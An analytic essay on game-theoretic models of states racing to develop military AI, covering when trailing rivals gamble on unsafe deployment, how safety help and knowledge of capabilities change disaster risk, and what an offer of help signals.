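The idea comes from the study of war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled citizens who know less than their leader about a foreign conflict. Because the citizens cannot tell whether a decision to fight was wise, they judge the leader by the result and remove one who fails. This threat discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, stopping would mean losing office, so the leader has a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end.

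Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader with no taste for risk as such may still gamble when losing and avoid gambling when winning, even if everyone is fully informed. In their model, a leader needs the support of a majority of a group, and each member is more likely to give it if the conflict ends well. Suppose the group has 200 members and outcomes run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). By their formula, a losing leader who accepts an outcome of 0.4 has an 8 percent chance of keeping office. A gamble with equal chances of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 46 percent. A winning leader who can be sure of 0.6 has a 92 percent chance, which an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut to 54 percent.

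The historical case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction. German leaders no longer expected to win the war by other means, and they feared that a disappointing peace would bring revolution at home. They chose the submarine campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders knew the campaign was likely but still offered peace terms they expected Germany to reject.

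Race models usually treat a state as a single actor, so they leave out conflict between leaders and citizens. A ruler who would lose power after a defeat may consider defeat almost as bad as a disaster, even if most of the country does not. In that case, the ruler's enmity (η) is the one that matters in the race.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

The same reasoning applies to a state with no domestic conflict. Suppose the payoffs are 0 for winning, −η for losing and −1 for a disaster, with enmity η equal to 0.6. The state's rival is waiting for a safer version of a system. The state can wait too, or it can deploy now, with a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 28 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of ending up back where it started.

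| | Level with its rival | Far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by waiting | 50% | 10% |
| Payoff from waiting | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| Payoff from deploying | −0.37 | −0.49 |
| Choice | Wait | Deploy |

Both states fear a disaster equally and face the same odds of one. The level state refuses to gamble because a disaster would take away a good chance of a safe win. The trailing state gambles because it would probably have lost anyway, so a disaster would take less from it.

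In general, a state in this position deploys if

d / (d + w) < η(1 − p)

Here d is the chance that the deployment causes a disaster, w is the chance that it wins, and p is the chance of winning by waiting. The left side is the share of decisive results that are disasters, 44 percent in the example. The level state would tolerate up to 30 percent and the trailing state up to 54 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

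### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

A trailing state is dangerous only if it has some version of the technology to gamble with. Stafford and colleagues make this precise in their second proposition, which compares the disaster risk when one state leads with the risk when the two are tied. In their model, the weaker version of the technology carries the full-deployment risk, δ₀, for a trailing state at the first knowledge level, but only the partial-deployment risk, δ₁, for a state at the second.

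The comparison depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the weaker version, which is the chance that it has any effect, whether victory or disaster. There are three regions:

- If the product is at most 2δ₁, neither state deploys anything before it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If the product is between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, τ (tau), a tie is riskier than a gap. The laggard waits, but if it catches up, both states deploy the weaker version.
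- If the product is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie. The laggard deploys without waiting to catch up.

The first threshold comes from the choice a tied state faces. If both states wait, each has an even chance of winning and expects a loss of η/2. Deploying the weaker version might end the race at once and avoid that expected loss, but it adds a disaster risk of δ₁. With effectiveness q, the state deploys if qη/2 > δ₁, or ηq > 2δ₁. A laggard that learns slowly expects to lose almost all of η by waiting, but its deployment carries the higher risk δ₀, so it deploys once ηq exceeds roughly δ₀.

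Stafford and colleagues plot the three regions with δ₀ at 11 percent, δ₁ at 1 percent and a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a knowledge level. The stronger version achieves nothing 75 percent of the time. The next table shows the solution to their model for these values and an effectiveness of 14 percent, which together put τ at about 0.11.

| Enmity | Enmity × effectiveness | Leader | Laggard | Disaster risk from a gap | Disaster risk from a tie |
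|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | Waits | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | Deploys the weaker version | Deploys the weaker version | 40.7% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys a system with an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and only a 3 percent chance of winning. With the leader's knowledge, it could get the same effectiveness with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of winning.

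In the middle rows, a tie is at most 3.4 percentage points riskier than a gap, but in the last row a gap is riskier by 34 points.

If the weaker version is less effective, even a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 waits. With an effectiveness of 12 percent instead of 14, its deployment would win only 1 percent of the time and still cause a disaster 11 percent of the time. Because the laggard now waits, the risk from a gap falls from 40.7 to 7.8 percent. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is hopelessly behind and accepts defeat, whereas a runner who is less far behind knows that cutting a corner could still win the race.

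The proposition holds when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is in a middle range, and states learn either slowly or quickly enough. Computations by Stafford and colleagues suggest that a tie is also at least as safe as a gap for many other values when enmity and effectiveness are both high.

### Does a hopeless laggard really give up?

Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer. They describe a situation called Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. In their model, the laggard is more tempted to race the further behind it is. If the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, a state level with a pausing rival races when its enmity is above 0.39. That threshold falls to 0.22 for a state that trails by 0.2 in capability, and to 0.19 for one that trails by 0.5.

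The difference comes from who can cause a disaster. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner can. A laggard 0.5 behind raises its chance of winning from 0.7 to 2.9 percent by racing. If it wins, disaster follows 15 percent of the time, so the total disaster risk from its racing is only 0.4 percent. A hopeless laggard races because doing so creates little risk for itself or others. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard's system can cause a disaster however slim its chance of winning, so a hopeless laggard has good reason to stop.

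The second assumption seems more realistic for battle-management agents, because a poor system could start a war by mistake even if it isn't good enough to win one. Both models still predict that a side that is far behind adds little danger, although for different reasons.

### Two kinds of help to a laggard

One kind of help makes the laggard's present system safer. A rival might share a test that finds faults in agents the laggard has already built. In the model, this lowers the disaster risk of the laggard's weaker version. The other kind raises the laggard's knowledge, so that it can reach the same performance more safely. The rival might teach the laggard's engineers how to design agents that recognise a military exercise. In the model, this moves the laggard up to the leader's knowledge level.

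The next table applies both kinds of help to the same race, with effectiveness at 14 percent. Making a system safer does not change its effectiveness, so the system wins more often as it causes fewer disasters.

| Help to the laggard | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (its system has an 11% chance of disaster) | 6.7% | 40.7% |
| Its system's chance of disaster falls to 8% | 6.7% | 30.6% |
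| Its system's chance of disaster falls to 7% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Its system's chance of disaster falls to 3% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Its system's chance of disaster falls to 1% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| It gains the leader's level of knowledge | 6.8% | 6.8% |

A bitter laggard is already deploying and continues to deploy when it receives help, so every improvement to its system lowers the risk. A moderately hostile laggard waits at first, then deploys once the chance of disaster drops below about 7.3 percent. At that point the total risk roughly quadruples, and it returns to its original level only if the help makes the laggard's system slightly safer than the leader's.

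Knowledge works better in both columns, removing most of the danger from a bitter laggard and adding almost none from a moderate one. But this depends on tied states choosing the weaker version, because knowledge also lets the laggard build the stronger version. In the paper's main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.6 and a δ₀ of 32 percent, tied states deploy the stronger version, so bringing the laggard level would raise the disaster risk from 11.3 to 33.6 percent. With an enmity of 0.3 and a δ₀ of 22 percent, tied states use the weaker version, but the risk still rises from 3.7 to 8.7 percent because the laggard was waiting before it caught up.

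Gradual help could also make a laggard more reckless. Stafford and colleagues expect this to happen when a frustrated laggard with little capability starts to catch up, and help that stops halfway could make a hopeless laggard more capable while still leaving it behind.

### How the leader responds

A safer laggard is still a competitor. If the laggard's system has a chance d of causing a disaster and an effectiveness of q, each use of it costs the leader an expected

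d + (q − d)η

Cutting d by one percentage point lowers this loss by only 1 − η points, because some of the avoided disasters become victories for the laggard. At an enmity η of 0.9, cutting d from 11 to 1 percent lowers the loss from 0.137 to 0.127. The leader faces almost the same threat as before, so it has little reason to become more careful itself.

Passing on knowledge takes time, and the leader may act before the laggard has absorbed it. In the race at an enmity of 0.15, both states wait while each has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. If teaching raises the laggard's chance to 5 percent until it catches up, the leader no longer expects to master the technology first, so it deploys the weaker version at once. The disaster risk rises from 3.4 to 6.7 percent. Stafford and colleagues compare this to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its advantage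 to shrink.

The leader sometimes gains by sharing knowledge, but in these examples only when enmity is high. At an enmity of 0.9, it expects a payoff of −0.51 if it keeps its lead over a reckless laggard and −0.49 if it shares and the race becomes a tie, so sharing is slightly better. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing would lower its expected payoff from −0.08 to −0.30, so it would refuse.

### An experiment on falling behind

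In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant play a company in a race against one other participant. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

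Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe |
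|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, but most choices were Unsafe, even in the group where always choosing Unsafe left both players with almost nothing.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60. They found no difference (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two (d = 0.34 and 0.32). That difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in an analysis that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

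The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe choice (p = 0.048). This association was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, with players who were further ahead choosing Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

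This design also makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of a player's character. Everyone started level and Safe always moved a player forward by 1 step, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival. A state that trails because it has fewer chips or engineers is in a different situation.

Players who chose Safe always gave up half a step and some points, and no player could help another, so the experiment did not test the effect of making safety less of a sacrifice. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models harms both sides. A player who had chosen Unsafe could still be sure of avoiding a setback by losing the race. In a simplified model of the game, Fernández Domingos and Han find that when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, a player can do better by deliberately staying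 half a step behind.

The comparison between groups does bear on the first kind of help, which makes a given system safer. If a winner chose Unsafe as often as the average player, the setback risk would be about 33 percent when the maximum was 60 percent, and 6 percent when the maximum was 10 percent. People took somewhat more risk when Unsafe development was safer, but far too little to cancel the benefit. These players were already choosing Unsafe more than half the time, so they resemble a bitter laggard more than a cautious one.

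### Whether to aim help at the laggard

The case for helping a laggard is strongest when the laggard is hostile, capable and already deploying systems it does not understand. In the numerical example, giving such a laggard the leader's knowledge cuts the disaster risk from 41 to 7 percent, and even a modest improvement to its present system makes the race safer. The experiment offers some indirect support, because people tended to copy a rival's Unsafe choices. If states do the same, making one side more careful could make the other more careful too.

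The first argument against helping such a laggard is that it is hard to recognise. A state that stays out of the race because its technology is too dangerous could look much like one that is about to gamble, and the same test method that would restrain the gambler would tempt the other state to enter. Lasting openness between great powers carries a similar risk. Stafford and colleagues expect it to calm bitter rivals that end up level, but also to make incapable laggards capable and encourage any side with a temporary lead to exploit it quickly.

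Stafford and colleagues' model also supports two opposite ways for other countries to restrain a laggard that is ready to gamble. They could help it catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating either as a general rule for managing gaps between great powers. They see the model mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments, and think it may work better to build institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

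Help can also come with a condition of that sort. Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. In some circumstances, both sides keep to it without outside enforcement. The pact gives the laggard something to lose by gambling, which safety help alone does not.

Reducing enmity avoids the problem of choosing whom to help. In the race with an effectiveness of 14 percent, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 40.7 to 6.7 percent. The risk would fall by as much if the laggard caught up, but lowering enmity lets the leader keep its lead.

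## How knowledge of the rival's capability changes the result

Advice about helping a leader or a laggard is useful only to someone who can tell which is which. Most of the results so far assume that everyone can, but real states hide their military programs. A state may know from its own exercises how well its battle-management agents perform but have only a rough idea of how well its rival's do.

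Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the same race model under three conditions. In the first, neither side knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each side knows only its own capability. The Soviet Union came close to this with its biological weapons program, which it ran in closed cities that most maps left out. In the third, both sides know both capabilities, perhaps through spying or public tests like the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

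### The safety rule in each condition

The rules are simplest when the better performer always wins. As before, every capability up to μ is equally likely, and both sides know μ.

Neither capability known: each side's safety = min(1, μ/(2η))

Only its own known: a side's safety = min(1, x/(1 + η))

Both known: leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

A side that knows nothing about capabilities expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety by 0.01, the chance that it wins but causes a disaster rises by 0.005. The cut also raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth η × s more than losing when both sides have a safety level of s. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(2η), so both sides stop cutting safety there.

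A side that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. A weak side will probably lose whatever it does, so it gives up little by making its few wins more dangerous, while a strong side will probably win and so has more to lose by doing the same. Neither can adjust its care to whether the rival is close behind or far ahead.

When both sides' capabilities are known, the earlier rule applies and only the gap between them (Δ) matters. Two strong sides that are almost level therefore take as little care as two weak sides separated by the same gap.

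The next table applies the rules to three pairs of states, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9.

| The two capabilities | Disaster risk if neither is known | If each side knows only its own | If both are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 20% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 20% | 84% | 89% |

If luck also affects who wins, the rules become more complicated. Let F(c) be the probability that the rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. The rules for the first two conditions are then

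neither known: s = min(1, μ / (2η × [F(μ) − F(0)]))

only its own known: s = min(1, ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η)

where the integral covers every c up to x. More luck spreads F out, which raises safety in both rules. When both capabilities are known, no simple formula exists, but below full safety the equilibrium meets two conditions. If P is the leader's chance of winning,

m × (1 − P) × (leader's safety − (1 − η) × laggard's safety) = 1

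m × P × (laggard's safety − (1 − η) × leader's safety) = 1

The term in the last brackets is what a side gains by winning instead of losing. When the race is less decisive (m is lower), that gain must be larger before cutting safety is worthwhile, so both sides keep more of their safety.

### Which condition is safest

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which neither side knows its own or its rival's capability is never riskier than one in which each side knows only its own. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also finds that it is never riskier than a race in which both sides know both capabilities. A side has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is weak, or to cut corners if it doesn't know the race is close.

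Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on decisiveness. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, a graph in the published paper shows that knowing both capabilities is safer below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. The percentages here come from the paper's formulas and are averages over all the capabilities the two sides might have.

| Decisiveness (m) | Neither known | Only its own known | Both known |
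|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| Better performer always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The largest differences are between the first column and the other two. Once each side knows its own capability, learning the rival's capability changes the average risk by only a few percentage points in this example. That difference disappears in the last row because 1.44 happens to be almost exactly the value of μ at which the two conditions are equally dangerous in a perfectly decisive race with this enmity.

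According to the 2022 draft, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only at "extreme values" of m. "Extreme" seems too strong, since the switch happens at m = 6, where a side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a side with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. Leads could be at least that decisive in many military races, especially near the end.

### Why the average hides two opposite effects

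Learning the rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the sides learn. This table shows the disaster risk at each capability gap when both capabilities are known and enmity is 0.9.

| Capability gap | m = 5 | m = 10 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 73% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 27% | 11% |
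| 1.2 | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The leader can be careful without losing its lead when the capability gap is wide, but both sides are tempted to cut safety when it is narrow. If μ is 1.44, the gap is below 0.2 in about a quarter of races and above 0.9 in one in seven.

When luck matters more, risk falls mainly in close races. Halving m from 10 to 5 makes luck matter more and halves what two equal sides can each gain from a small cut in safety, so they double their safety from 0.22 to 0.44. A side that knows only its own capability can't tell when it is in a close race, so it has less reason to change. Most of the risk it creates arises when it is weak, and a weak side still has reason to gamble when luck matters more. Halving m therefore cuts the average risk from 52 to 39 percent when both capabilities are known, but only from 47 to 41 percent when each side knows just its own.

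### Correcting the claim that information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2013 paper that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. They call this an information hazard, a term for true information that causes harm when it spreads. Roussel and colleagues summarised the paper the same way in 2026, writing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

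The body of the 2013 paper is more careful than its abstract. It notes that public knowledge can be the safer condition when both enmity and μ are low. Its formulas give these risks for a perfectly decisive race:

| μ | Enmity (η) | Neither known | Only its own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

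The last two rows show why public knowledge becomes relatively worse as μ rises. If each side knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only when both sides are weak. Doubling μ halves the chance that any one side is weak, so the chance that both are weak falls to a quarter of what it was. If both sides know both capabilities, the winner is dangerous whenever the capabilities are close, and doubling μ only roughly halves the chance that they are close.

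Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, which further weakens the case for secrecy. Even with bitter enemies and a μ at which secrecy has no advantage to begin with, openness is safer once m falls below about 6. The only part of the original claim that still holds is that complete ignorance is safest. Few governments could act on this, because a state can hide its test results from a rival but cannot easily avoid learning them itself. The paper treats complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know.

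Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early stages of research, when progress is hard to predict, and secrecy suits the final stages. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because states that believe the race is decisive will take fewer safety precautions. But the states in their model cannot choose what to reveal. In practice, a leading state may want to advertise a wide lead and hide a narrow one, and its rival would make inferences from its silence.

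Knowing how capable a rival is also differs from knowing what it is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, as in the earlier example of secret development. In a separate model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they find that both firms may race forever if news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly. Faster news can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Secrecy about capability could therefore make a close race calmer but any agreement to slow down harder to keep.

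### Four cases from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of knowledge and capability gap. They label the laggard's risk in each case only as high or low. The following example shows where the labels come from. In a perfectly decisive race with enmity at 0.5, the leader has a capability of 1.4, and the laggard has 1.3 if the gap is small or 0.4 if it is large.

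| Case | What the sides know | Gap | Label in the paper | Laggard's safety in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Only their own capability | Small | Low risk | 0.87 |
| US–Soviet missile race | Only their own capability | Large | High risk | 0.27 |
| Space race | Both capabilities | Small | High risk | 0.10 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both capabilities | Large | Low risk | 0.50 |

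In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. Instead of giving up, the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. According to the paper, the United States thought it was weak but had no proof of Soviet strength, so it gambled, as a weak side does when capabilities are private.

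This case fits less well than it seems to. The United States had 40 missiles when it learned that it was ahead, and more than 1,000 by 1965. So most of the build-up came after it discovered its wide lead, which should have calmed the race. The number of missiles also measures effort rather than safety, and the paper distinguishes races to build more weapons from races to develop new ones. A better test would be whether American engineers skipped safety checks while they believed they were behind and restored them after 1961.

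The space race better fits the idea that discovering a close rival speeds up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program little urgency because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States tried to launch a satellite in December and failed, then succeeded in January 1958. But the satellites put few people outside the programs at risk, whereas a disaster in the model harms both sides. Although Emery-Xu and colleagues label the space race's risk as high, they concede in a note that it probably carried less overall risk than many other technology races.

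South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, finished its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its secrecy may well have prevented other countries from reacting. The paper's choice to class the case as a small gap with a capable leader is harder to understand, because the two superpowers it names as South Africa's adversaries were far ahead. If the relevant rivals were neighbouring countries, they were not racing at all, and the model gives neither side the option to stay out. Each side in the model also knows that it has a rival.

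Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The paper argues that countries such as Argentina and Brazil saw no point in racing because everyone could see how far behind they were. But it also mentions the technology they received and the threat of international retaliation, and either could explain their restraint without the model. When a weak country does build a bomb, as North Korea did, the paper attributes it to high enmity. That explanation fits the model, but without a separate measure of enmity, it is hard to count such a case as evidence against the model.

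High enmity could make a weak laggard less careful when capabilities are public than when they are private. At an enmity of 0.9, the weak laggard in the table has a safety level of 0.21 if capabilities are private and only 0.10 if they are public. The public race is still safer overall because the leader can adopt full safety and still almost certainly win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues present the cases as illustrations, which should not be treated as confirmation of the model. One case for each combination can show what the model's mechanisms might look like in practice, but not how often they occur, especially when the researchers know how each case ended before they decide whether the gap was small or large. The cases also differ in technology, period and the number of countries involved. Stronger evidence would come from listing races in advance, then judging the gap by what officials believed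 at the time and safety by the tests they skipped.

### Helping a rival whose position is known

The rest of this discussion is inferred by combining the information conditions with the earlier formula for unequal safety costs. No published paper reports these results.

Suppose state A could give state B a test method that lowers B's cost of safety from 1 to 0.75 while A's own cost stays at 1. Enmity is 0.5, the better performer always wins, and each state knows its own capability and its rival's.

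| B's position | Disaster risk without help | Disaster risk with help |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Ahead by 0.2 | 60% | 20% |
| Ahead by 0.05 | 90% | 80% |
| Behind by 0.05 | 90% | 92% |
| Behind by 0.2 | 60% | 68% |
| Behind by 0.5 | 0% | 20% |

If A knows that B is ahead by 0.2, it should share the method. Sharing lowers the disaster risk by 40 percentage points. It also doubles A's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.4, because A will probably lose to a much safer rival. If A knows that B is behind by 0.2, it should keep the method to itself, because sharing would raise the risk and lower A's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.32.

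### When the helper has to guess

Now suppose A must decide whether to share before it knows who is ahead, although both capabilities will become known before either state deploys. A's intelligence service thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is ahead by 0.2 and a 20 percent chance that B is behind by 0.2. Sharing would lower the expected risk from 60 to about 30 percent, so A shares. If B turns out to be behind, the actual risk is 68 percent, and A's help has made the race more dangerous.

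Sharing can lower the expected risk even if A isn't very sure that B is ahead. With these two possibilities, it does so as long as the chance that B is ahead is more than one in six. If the alternative is that B is behind by 0.5, the chance has to be more than one in three, because sharing with a rival that far behind would disturb a race that was already safe.

The most harmful mistake in the table is therefore to help a rival that is far behind. Confusing a slight lead with a slight deficit matters much less, because two nearly equal states are in great danger with or without the help. Large mistakes did happen in the missile race. An American official in the late 1950s who believed the Air Force's estimates would have thought that giving the Soviet Union a safety method meant helping the leader, but the 1961 count put the Soviet Union far behind.

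The danger of helping a laggard also depends on the two states knowing which of them is behind. Suppose neither state learns either state's capability, and μ is 0.6, which makes the average gap 0.2. Without help, both states choose a safety level of 0.6, and the disaster risk is 40 percent. If B's cost of safety falls to 0.75, B raises its safety to 0.87, A raises its own to 0.71, and the risk falls to 20 percent. A has less reason to skimp on safety because it has no known lead to defend and losing to a safer rival is less bad.

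### When the help itself reveals capability

Safety help may change what the states know about each other's capability. Written instructions for a test reveal little about how good either side's agents are, though the offer may reveal something about the sender's intentions. Joint trials could reveal a great deal about the agents. Suppose two states are in a perfectly decisive race, each at first knowing only its own capability, and both adopt a method that makes safety a tenth cheaper.

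| | Disaster risk before | Method adopted in private | Method adopted in joint trials that reveal both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemies (μ = 2, η = 1) | 33% | 27% | 38% |
| Milder rivals (μ = 1, η = 0.5) | 56% | 51% | 38% |

Between the bitter enemies, the joint trials raise the risk more than the method lowers it. The method would have to make safety almost a quarter cheaper just to return the risk to 33 percent. Between the milder rivals, the trials lower the risk more than the method does. A government that wants to share safety methods therefore has to choose how to share them as well as whom to help. In a close, decisive race between bitter enemies, it would do better to send a test that the rival can run alone.

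## What an offer of safety help reveals about the sender

A rival can learn something about the sender even from a test it can run alone, because engineers write tests for systems they have or expect to have. Suppose a state offers a method for checking that a large group of battle-management agents will still follow orders after losing contact with headquarters. The rival will suspect that the sender is building such a group. It may also conclude that the sender has a comfortable lead, since it is willing to give the method away.

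The help itself can reveal more than the offer does. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, which test AI systems for their governments, could share with their foreign counterparts. A detailed evaluation method may include techniques for drawing a dangerous capability out of a system, which others could use to do the same. Leaked test results can also point a competitor towards research it had not thought promising.

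News that a technology works can either discourage or encourage a rival. In Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, a leading firm can announce a patent application without giving technical details. The announcement can deter the follower from investing if the two firms' research projects have little in common, but when the projects are very similar, the follower becomes more confident that its own will succeed and invests. A state working on the same kind of agents as the sender might likewise treat an offer of tests as evidence that such agents can be built.

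### Signals and silence

Signalling theory began with employers who cannot see how able a job applicant is. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for able people. If only able people study, employers can tell able and less able applicants apart, which economists call a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both groups make the same choice, so employers cannot infer ability from it.

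Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, explained why silence can be revealing too. Suppose a state's lead over its rival is 0, 0.2 or 0.4, each equally likely. The state can prove the size of its lead without losing anything, and it benefits if the rival thinks the lead is large. If the state stayed silent in all three cases, the rival would assume the average, 0.2, so a state with a lead of 0.4 would prove it. The rival would then assume that a silent state has an average lead of 0.1, so a state with a lead of 0.2 would prove it too. Only a state with no lead would stay silent, so the rival can infer from silence that the state has no lead.

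Several of this argument's assumptions do not hold for safety help. Giving help hurts the sender by making the rival more competitive. The sender may not have a suitable method, and it may not want its lead to look large. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, though it can still do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI helper can publicly prove what type of defender an attacker faces. On average the defender does worse than it would without the helper, because the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness. The defender could avoid the loss if the helper committed in advance to revealing nothing.

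### How an offer changes the receiver's choice

No published race model seems to treat an offer of safety help as a signal. Roussel and colleagues assume the leader's advantage is known, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure as a subject for future research. The example below adds an offer to their model.

The receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be level or far ahead, with a capability lead of 0.5. A sender that is far ahead offers help 80 percent of the time, and a level one offers it 20 percent of the time. In 100 races, the receiver would see 40 offers from senders that are far ahead and 10 from level ones. An offer therefore raises the probability that the sender is far ahead from 50 percent to 80 percent (40 out of 50), while no offer lowers it to 20 percent (10 out of 50).

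The next table shows the safety level the receiver then chooses in equilibrium when decisiveness (m) is 10. The sender knows its own lead. The table leaves out any change the method makes to the receiver's cost of safety, so it shows only the effect of the information.

| What the receiver has seen | Chance that the sender is far ahead | Receiver's safety at enmity 0.5 | Receiver's safety at enmity 1 |
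|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the sender is level | 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| No offer | 20% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| An offer | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Proof that the sender is far ahead | 100% | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The same offer makes a moderately hostile receiver (enmity 0.5) more careful and a very hostile one (enmity 1) less careful. A sender that is far ahead has enough of a lead to make its system safe. At enmity 0.5, losing to a safe system is a fairly good outcome for the receiver, so it has less reason to try to win with a dangerous one. At enmity 1, the receiver gains nothing from a rival's safe win, so it is left with only a weak side's usual reason to gamble on safety. The two effects cancel at an enmity of about 0.78.

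If the sender really is far ahead, its offer lowers the disaster risk from 30 to 21 percent at enmity 0.5, compared with silence, but raises it from 52 to 56 percent at enmity 1.

The change can be sharper when the receiver has only two options. In the earlier example, it could wait or deploy a system that causes a disaster in 44 percent of its decisive results. Waiting gave it a 50 percent chance of winning if it was level and 10 percent if it was far behind. The receiver puts its chance of winning by waiting at 18 percent after an offer and 42 percent after silence. At an enmity of 0.6, it tolerates disasters in up to 49 percent of decisive results after an offer, so it deploys. After silence, it tolerates them in at most 35 percent, so it waits. At an enmity of 0.5, it waits in both cases.

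### Bluffing and hiding a lead

The 80 and 20 percent probabilities are assumptions, and a sender may have reasons to behave differently. This table shows what each kind of sender expects from the race in the first example, again leaving out the effect of the method itself.

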